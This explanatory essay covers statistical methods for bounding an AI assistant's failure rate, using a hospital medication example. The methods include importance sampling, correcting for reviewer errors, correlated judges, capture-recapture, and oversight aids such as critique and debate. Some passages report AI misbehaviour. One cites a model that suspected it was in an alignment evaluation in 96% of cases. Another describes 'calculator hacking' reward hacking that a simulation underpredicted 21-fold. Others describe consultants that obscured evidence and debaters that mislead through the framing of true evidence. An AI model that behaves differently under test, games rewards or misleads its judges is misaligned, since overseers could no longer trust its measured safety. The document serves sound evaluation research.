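Comparing each new version's outputs with the previous version's can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. The hospital could keep 3,000 patient records that the developers never see, and run each new version on all of them. If a program finds that the drug, dose and schedule are unchanged in 2,940 drafts, the pharmacists' earlier verdicts on those still apply, and they need to read only the other 60. The new version is then tested on all 3,000 records with a fiftieth of the reading. This works only while the records stay secret and still resemble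 those of the hospital's current patients, and each reuse reveals a little more to the developers about what the test contains.

Assessors can also make use of partial trust in an update. Zhao points to conservative Bayesian methods, which earlier software researchers devised for assessors who can defend a few beliefs but not a complete set of prior probabilities. The assessors state those beliefs and calculate the worst result consistent with them.

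Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that the new version fails on no more than one draft in 10,000, and assumes nothing about the remaining 10%. Before any test, the worst case is that the assistant always fails if the hospital is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next draft could be as high as 10%. A run of 1,000 drafts without a failure rules that out. The worst case is then an assistant that fails about once in 1,000 drafts, and the run has made even that less likely. The chance of failure on the next draft is now at most about 1.4 in 10,000, while someone who started with no knowledge of the failure rate would put it at about ten in 10,000.

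The gain comes almost entirely from the initial 90%, so the hospital has to justify that number. It could look at how many earlier updates made the assistant worse, but a good record doesn't show that this update is sound. Littlewood thinks the only good grounds for high confidence in a particular fix come from running the software for a long time without a failure from it.

Another way to deal with uncertain prior opinions is to calculate the result for a set of plausible priors and report the range, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) do in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. A wide range shows that the conclusion depends more on the assessor's opinion than on the tests.

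### Reaching rarer failures with fewer labels

With random sampling, pharmacists spend most of their time on drafts that are unlikely to fail. If the hospital knows where failures are concentrated, it can use stratified sampling, which divides the drafts into groups and samples each group separately. The overall failure rate is the sum of W × p over the groups, where W is a group's share of all drafts and p is its failure rate.

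Suppose 2% of drafts are for drugs that can kill if a patient takes them on the wrong schedule, and the hospital wants to show that no more than one in 100,000 drafts has a fatal schedule. If no other drug can cause this failure, the hospital only has to show a rate below one in 2,000 among drafts for the dangerous drugs. That takes 5,990 of those drafts, instead of 299,572 drafts for all drugs. The smaller number is enough only if the list of dangerous drugs is complete. As Zhao notes, reweighting can't replace observations from cases that the test left out.

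Importance sampling extends this idea. Testers draw cases from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weight each case to correct for the change. If P(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the failure rate is the average over test cases of

P(x) / Q(x) × (1 if x is a failure, 0 if not).

A case that turns up 100 times as often in the test as in use therefore counts as one hundredth of a case. The estimate is correct on average as long as the testers know how likely each case is in the test and in use, and every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

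*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models' responses. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single safe answer may be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the 313 harmful questions tested, but when the model answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

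To estimate the probability of such rare responses from fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, though they used 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, for example, they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They could not check their estimates for the rarest cases against ordinary samples, and they left out questions for which those samples contained no harmful answer.

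The method requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents its model won't have. It also requires a reliable judge of harm, but Angell and colleagues used an AI judge that can make mistakes. Each estimate covers only one wording of a question. In one case, rewording a harmful question raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. A hospital would need estimates for many wordings, in proportion to how often its doctors use them.

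*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by Wu and Hilton (2024) estimates how often random inputs cause three very small language models to produce a particular token. The tokens chosen had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs, and ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually have found no examples.

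One approach was importance sampling, which involved searching for inputs that made the token more likely. The other, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that produces the token. In its main version, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal activity on n inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. They then counted how often the token would have appeared across the resulting n² artificial records. The estimate relies on the assumption that the two parts vary independently.

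Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling fails if the search can't find an example. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on the same problem, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest events. Activation extrapolation avoided these zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

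Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. An event with a probability of one in 100 million could be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. If overestimates and underestimates count as equally bad, the method was more accurate than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equal on the third. If underestimates count as much worse, as they might in a safety decision, activation extrapolation could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

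These experiments differ greatly from the hospital case. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the "failure" was a single token that a program could recognise. Nobody can calculate the probability of every patient record that way. Still, Wu and Hilton show how deliberate attacks could help estimate a failure rate. Any method of searching for failures can become importance sampling if testers can calculate how much more often each input comes up in the search than in ordinary use, but human attackers can't supply that figure.

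### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

Another approach is to estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given bad output, even if it has not yet done so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

For a query with probability q of producing the bad output, they calculated a score,

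ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises with q. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then ln S falls in a roughly straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

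They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

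A factor of ten is a large margin for a safety claim, and some errors were much larger. The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest.

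The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one large collection, and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test. A fault that affects only patients on a rare combination of drugs might not raise the risk even slightly in any draft the pharmacists had seen.

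### Whether the reviewed cases represent use

Reviewing even three million drafts does not establish a low failure rate if the drafts are not representative of those the AI will produce in use. Littlewood reports that the intensive tests considered in the original assessment of Sizewell B's software were not statistically representative of the demands the software would meet, so they could not support a direct claim about its reliability.

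Zhao compares reliability tests to a driving examination and tests that look for faults to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the hardest manoeuvres. Most AI benchmarks are closer to practice because they concentrate on difficult tasks. Zhao argues more broadly that a language model has no single reliability, because users ask for different things and may disagree about what counts as a failure. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would succeed about 87% of the time for a user who drew nine-tenths of their questions from the first set and the rest from the second, and about 59% of the time for a user with the opposite mix.

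A hospital-wide average can hide the same difference. If 2% of drafts are for children, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. If none of the 3,000 has a failure, the hospital can rule out an overall failure rate above 0.1%, but for children's drafts it can only rule out a rate above about 4.9%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% for children too, the pharmacists would have to read nearly 3,000 children's drafts.

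The formula also assumes that drafts fail independently, which is doubtful if many concern the same patient. Suppose 3,000 drafts come from 300 patients with ten drafts each, and the outcomes for one patient have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard correction for clustered samples, the 3,000 drafts contain about as much information as 545 independent ones, so the lowest failure rate the hospital can rule out rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Similarly, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because an early mistake in a long conversation or an agent's work can affect everything that follows.

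OpenAI has tested how well reviewed cases predict a model's behaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the same graders counted them in its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

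The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

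The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of reward hacking that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. More data would not have fixed this error. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that they could not reproduce exactly. If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The conversations also came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

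Errors of this size matter more than the choice between 95% and 99% confidence. If the hospital thinks its test conditions could understate the real failure rate by a factor of five, it needs five times as many clean drafts to support the same claim. A 21-fold error would turn a demonstrated rate of one in 10,000 into about one in 480.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in their simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. The hospital could similarly test each new version on last month's real instructions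 and patient records. It would then have to check the results against a random sample of drafts from the wards, since future patients may differ from last month's.

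## How reviewers' errors distort the measured failure rate

Those calculations assume perfect reviewers, but in the hospital's first round the pharmacists caught only 70% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the acceptable drafts.

Let p be the true failure rate, s the reviewers' sensitivity and a their false alarm rate. The share of outputs they flag is then

F = s × p + a × (1 − p).

For the first round, this gives 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.076, or 76 flags in 1,000 drafts. Solving for the true failure rate gives

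p = (F − a) / (s − a).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs.

In the second round, the pharmacists flagged 57 drafts and no panel rechecked them all. If s and a were the same as before, the formula puts the failure rate at (0.057 − 0.05) / 0.65, or about 1.1%. Lee and colleagues also give the variance of the estimate. Rewritten for failures, it is approximately

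[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²,

where n is the number of outputs reviewed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable outputs and failures used to measure the reviewers' error rates. With n = 1,000, m₀ = 960 and m₁ = 40, a rough 95% interval runs from zero to 4.1%. The hospital therefore can't rule out that the assistant still fails on 4% of drafts, as it did in the first round.

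### When most flags are false

False alarms make up a larger share of reviewers' flags as failures become rarer. Suppose one in 10,000 drafts is a failure, and reviewers catch 90% of failures but wrongly flag 1% of acceptable drafts. Among a million drafts, they flag 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 acceptable drafts, so about 99% of their flags are false. AI judges have the same problem. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six of them on records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. If 1% of the records were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

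The Rogan-Gladen correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate at such low rates. If the hospital assumed a false alarm rate of 1% and the true rate were 0.99%, the estimated failure rate would be slightly below zero. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require reviewing about 3.8 million acceptable drafts.

A senior panel could instead recheck every flagged draft. It would read 10,089 of the million drafts and, if it made no mistakes, would confirm 90 failures. It would not see the ten failures that the pharmacists passed. Rechecking removes the false alarms, but the confirmed rate is still s × p, so the hospital has to divide it by s to estimate the true rate.

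When reviewers flag nothing (F = 0), the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true failure rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

The AI judge in that system noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the developers had connected the check only to missing replies and a few fixed tests, so none of these notes could trigger it. The hospital should likewise count a failure as caught only if someone stops the order, not if a pharmacist notices a wrong dose but records it as a formatting problem.

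### Adjusting the zero-failure bound

If a second check removes all false alarms, each output produces a confirmed failure with probability s × p. The zero-failure formula becomes (1 − sp)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means that n outputs without a confirmed failure rule out rates above about

3 / (ns).

| Reviewers' sensitivity | Rate that 3,000 clean outputs rule out | Clean outputs needed to rule out 0.1% |
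| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 4,300 |
| 44% | 0.23% | 6,800 |
| 20% | 0.50% | 15,000 |

Researchers make the same adjustment when they test whether a population is free of a disease. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses the full expression sp + a(1 − p) for the chance that a test is positive. In *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, all the formulas for testing freedom from disease allow for infected animals that test negative.

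Kaur points out that if a harm is too rare for any practical number of tests, better detection is the only way to make a result of no failures informative. At the hospital, raising the pharmacists' sensitivity from 20% to 40% would halve the number of drafts they need to read.

The hospital also has to allow for uncertainty in s. It estimated s at 70% from only 40 failures, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82%. If it cautiously uses 55%, 3,000 clean drafts rule out only failure rates above 0.18%.

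### Why sensitivity falls as review succeeds

Suppose 1% of the assistant's drafts contain a visible failure, such as a tenfold overdose, and the pharmacists catch 90% of these. Another 0.1% contain a hidden failure, such as a dose that is normally safe but dangerous with another drug the patient takes, and the pharmacists catch 5% of these. After several rounds of correction, visible failures are a hundred times rarer, but hidden failures are as common as before.

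| | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible failures | 1% | 0.01% | 100-fold |
| Hidden failures | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| True failure rate | 1.1% | 0.11% | 10-fold |
| Failures that reviewers catch and confirm | 0.905% | 0.014% | 65-fold |
| Average sensitivity | 82% | 13% | |

The hospital would see a 65-fold improvement when the true improvement was tenfold. This can happen even if the pharmacists are as careful as ever and neither kind of failure has become harder to notice. Their average sensitivity falls because they have helped remove the failures they were good at catching. If training also makes the remaining failures more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found, sensitivity will fall further.

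Correcting the measured rate of 0.014% by dividing it by the old sensitivity of 82% gives 0.017%, less than a sixth of the true rate. A zero-failure test that assumes the old sensitivity can also mislead. Under that assumption, 10,000 drafts without a confirmed failure would rule out rates above 0.036%. The assistant would have about a 25% chance of passing even though its true rate is three times that limit, and the test is supposed to keep that chance to 5%.

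The hospital therefore has to measure sensitivity again after every round. Lee and colleagues show that developers can reuse a judge's error rates on new data if its verdicts depend only on whether an output is correct. That condition fails here because the pharmacists' verdicts also depend on the kind of failure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the condition can fail badly for AI judges too. On biology questions, one judge's s − a was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Reusing error rates across the two models made the more accurate model look less accurate, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. A mismatch in error rates matters more when s − a is small, because the correction divides by s − a. Each retrained version of the hospital's assistant counts as a different model, so the reviewers'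 old error rates may not apply to it.

### Reviewers who miss the same failures

A second pharmacist can catch failures that the first misses. If each misses 30% of failures and their misses are independent, only 9% will get past both. In practice the share is probably higher, because two people are likely to struggle with the same drafts.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect for a similar problem. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote, hoping that a majority will never fail on the same input. The mathematics also applies to reviewers. Let m(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses failure x. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability m(x)². Averaged over all failures, the chance that both miss is

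(average of m)² + variance of m.

The variance is zero only if every failure is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, two reviewers both miss the same failure more often than independence would predict, even if they never communicate.

For example, suppose three-quarters of the failures are easy and a quarter are hard, and each pharmacist has a 10% chance of missing an easy one and a 90% chance of missing a hard one. Each pharmacist still misses 30% of failures on average. But both pharmacists miss 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9², or 21% of failures, more than twice the 9% expected under independence. Five pharmacists would all miss about 15%, compared with 0.2% under independence.

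A majority vote helps even less, because it usually overrules the one reviewer who notices a hard failure. Three of these pharmacists voting by majority would miss 26%, hardly better than one alone. If any one of the three could stop a draft, they would miss 18% but raise more false alarms.

Ghafouri's experiment shows the same effect in AI judges. The study planted 416 faults in correct records, one at a time, and compared how often each judge flagged the faulty record and the correct original. For the best judge, the difference between the two rates was 0.81. Combining all six judges raised it only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. The average judge caught 49% of the faults in which the agent had misreported a value from the patient's record, but a majority vote caught only 35%.

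Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information such panels contain. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

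These questions were hard, and each judge was wrong on about a third of them, so the figures may not carry over to rare medication errors. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found the same pattern with AI judges that checked product data. There, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a different model helped more than adding another prompt.

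Two reviewers who work in different ways can fail together less often than independence would predict. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model to two different methods. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

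Ghafouri's results include a possible example. A rule-based checker missed 29% of the planted faults, and a majority of the AI judges missed 13%. If those misses were independent, 3.8% of the faults would have escaped both, but only 3% did. The checker caught every skipped laboratory test and none of the wrong medical codes, while the majority of judges caught all the wrong codes. The hospital might gain more by pairing a pharmacist with a nurse who knows the patient than by adding another pharmacist with the same training.

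Shared misses may also have lowered the failure rate measured in Redwood Research's injury-filter experiment. Ziegler and colleagues brought in a third labeller only when the first two disagreed, so nobody rechecked an injury that both had missed. The labellers may have overlooked the same subtle injuries that the classifier did. If they caught only a fifth of the injuries that got past the classifier, the true failure rate would be about 0.015%, five times the reported 0.003%.

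### Planting failures and auditing passed outputs

All these corrections depend on the sensitivity s, which reviewers can't work out from their own flags. The most direct way to estimate it is to plant known failures among ordinary drafts and count how many the pharmacists catch. With about 320 planted failures, the hospital could estimate a sensitivity near 70% to within five percentage points.

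This works only if the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. People can plant only faults they have thought of, and an obvious overdose pasted into a tidy draft may be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes. Planting too many may also raise the pharmacists' sensitivity above its usual level, since people catch more failures when failures are common.

Reviewers should also see correct versions of the same drafts, though not side by side. When Ghafouri's judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of records with faults that left the answer unchanged. Their detection rate alone would have made them look moderately useful. Ghafouri also made harmless edits to 60 records to check that the judges were reacting to the faults and not the editing.

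The hospital can have experts audit a random sample of the drafts that reviewers passed, which avoids the need for artificial failures. *TensorBound* (2026) used a similar audit when searching bug reports for one type of software failure. Two people independently checked a sample of the reports that an initial filter had excluded and found four real failures. Scaled up to all the excluded reports, this implied about 45 missed failures, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. The filter had therefore kept between 70% and 95% of the failures. This range is wide because the audit found only four failures.

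Audits require more reading when failures are rare. If the assistant fails on one draft in 10,000 and the pharmacists catch 70% of failures, an expert would have to read more than 30,000 passed drafts, on average, to find one miss. Sampling more heavily from drafts about dangerous drugs would reduce the work, but the hospital would have to reweight the results.

The auditors also have to be better than the reviewers they audit. If the senior panel had also missed ten first-round failures that the pharmacists passed, the pharmacists' real sensitivity would be 28 out of 50, or 56%, instead of 70%.

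### Estimating misses from the overlap between reviewers

Capture-recapture estimates how many failures reviewers missed, without needing an expert to find them. Ecologists developed the method to count animals by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software researchers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection.

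Suppose one pharmacist finds 30 failures in a set of drafts, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second pharmacist caught 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that is also the second pharmacist's sensitivity for all failures, then 24 is 60% of the total, which must be 40. In general,

total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

Together, the two pharmacists found 36 different failures, so the estimate is that they missed four.

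The calculation requires the two pharmacists' misses to be independent. In the earlier example of easy and hard failures, each pharmacist would find about 70 of 100, and 61 would be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 80. Together the two would have found 79, so the hospital would conclude that they had missed one, when they had missed 21. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults in practice because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions.

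False alarms make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the formula for a case in which one list is complete and correct. If the 30 failures the first pharmacist found were the only ones, and six of the second pharmacist's 24 flags were false alarms, the estimated total would still be 40 instead of the true 30. The hospital should recheck all flags before it counts the overlap.

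In Zhang and colleagues' study of the ordering agent, two people independently reviewed 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. The formula gives a total of about 17, only one more than the 16 they flagged between them. The second reviewer missed nearly half of what the first one found. We can't tell from the estimate how many defects were too subtle for both.

The method can work well under the right conditions. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used incomplete logs of AI agents' actions to estimate a total that a separate record had counted exactly. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, although Theodoro excluded another 23 because of data problems. In a separate simulation, the logs lost a further fifth of the actions that the remaining record couldn't capture. The intervals then contained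 the truth only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so a user could not have told from the output that the estimate was wrong. Reviewers who tend to miss the same failures could produce the same result.

With three or more reviewers, the hospital could use a Dawid-Skene model. It starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, often the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and false alarm rate. It then uses those rates to recalculate the chance that each draft is a failure, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If 4% of drafts are failures and three reviewers each have a sensitivity of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a draft that only one of them flags has about a 5% chance of being a failure, and the chance rises to 72% if two flag it.

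The model gives better reviewers more weight, but its standard form assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the correct verdict. If every reviewer passes a failure, the model will classify it as acceptable with high confidence. Kohli tested the model and accuracy-weighted voting on the AI panels. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved.

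### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

In other recent methods, an AI judge labels a large set of outputs and people label a small one. Prediction-powered inference starts with the AI's flag rate on the large set, then adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the outputs both judged. This can produce a narrower confidence interval than the human labels alone.

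Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a method for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit α. They use the human labels to estimate the AI judge's s and a, then calculate the flag rate that the judge should report at the limit:

a + (s − a) × α.

The model passes only if the judge's flag rate is below this threshold by a margin that allows for uncertainty in all the estimates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered inference is often more likely than their own method to certify a good model. Their method has the advantage of showing how reliable the judge is, though it would perform much better if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

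Their main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 AI labels and a limit of 25%, whereas the hospital's limit is 0.1%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that 100 randomly chosen drafts contain no failures, which would make it impossible to estimate the judge's sensitivity from them. Collecting 40 failures would take about 40,000 human-labelled drafts. If people caught every failure, the hospital could test the 0.1% limit directly with about 3,000 human-labelled drafts. The hospital could instead calibrate the judge on planted failures, but they would have to resemble the real ones.

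Kohli also cites a proof that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

None of these methods can detect a kind of failure that no reviewer or auditor recognises, such as a drug interaction unknown to everyone at the hospital. Nobody will know to plant that error, and the people who label drafts will accept it. The reviewers' sensitivity to it is zero, so 3/(ns) gives no upper limit on its rate, however many drafts they read.

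## Whether AI assistance and machine checking extend what reviewers can judge

A pharmacist who doesn't know that two drugs interact dangerously will approve every order that combines them. If an AI system points out the interaction and quotes the entry in a drug reference, the same pharmacist can confirm it in a minute. People can often check an objection that they would never have thought of. Much of the research on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well unaided) depends on this. An AI can point out flaws in an output, split a hard judgement into easier ones, or argue both sides while a person decides.

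Such help is worthwhile in a review loop only if it makes reviewers more sensitive to failures they would otherwise miss. It can also do harm, because a mistaken AI may lead reviewers to make the same mistake.

### Pointing out flaws

In critique, the reviewer sees an output alongside an AI's comments on it, usually attached to particular passages. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques.

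McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea to computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared how many other programmers and a critic model, CriticGPT, found. CriticGPT found substantially more, although the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments were more thorough than those working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself. They did report fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT.

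CriticGPT also looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported one, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but picking out suspicious answers is itself useful.

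CriticGPT handled only short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI AI reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. These abilities helped it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

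That percentage measures how useful the comments are, and the reviewer could still miss many bugs. Its developers deliberately gave up some sensitivity, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The same formula would justify many more warnings in a hospital. If a fatal order is 10,000 times as bad as either a quick check or a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile even when it has only a one in 5,000 chance of being right. But the formula gives every false alarm the same weight. In practice, pharmacists who had just dismissed 4,999 false alarms would probably dismiss the next warning too.

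*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps weaker AI models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's sensitivity to wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in its false alarm rate. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to show whether the improvement came from the critic's greater accuracy, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability.

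Several AI reviewers can all miss the same kind of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran a range of AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. AI reviewers might likewise fail to notice that a medication order leaves out an essential blood test.

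Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it's unclear how many mistaken comments a person would have to read to find those 93 errors. Reading mistaken comments can be a serious burden. In a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that people valued AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained that the AI reviews were too long and sometimes misread the papers.

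### Splitting the task

Decomposition gives the reviewer a series of smaller questions instead of one large one. The AI might answer those it is confident about, leave the rest to the reviewer, and combine the answers. For example, a pharmacist could check separately whether a dose matches the patient's weight, whether it suits their kidney function, and whether the drug is on their allergy list.

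Splitting a question into parts works only if people can judge each part separately and the answers together settle the original question. Suppose a patient has orders for three medicines that all contain paracetamol. Each dose could be within its limit while the total damages the liver. A pharmacist who checked only the separate doses would approve all three.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested decomposition on questions where an AI had been least confident. It raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on a reading test, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required a web search. It did not improve accuracy on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but missed whether the AI was acting deceptively.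 The size of each gain is uncertain because the study had only 191 questions across eight datasets.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to break a complex disagreement into simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

### Arguing both sides

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can direct the judge to the weakest step. The judge must still recognise that the step is weak.

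Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is closer than debate to the situation of someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer. It also describes earlier experiments in which many judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

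Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of about 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

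Debate clearly helped, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. Groups that used weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not statistically significant. Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges and sometimes made them less accurate.

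A debater can also mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of true evidence can change how people interpret it. For example, an AI could defend a dangerous dose by accurately quoting a trial in healthy adults, and a judge who verified the quotation might still reach the wrong conclusion.

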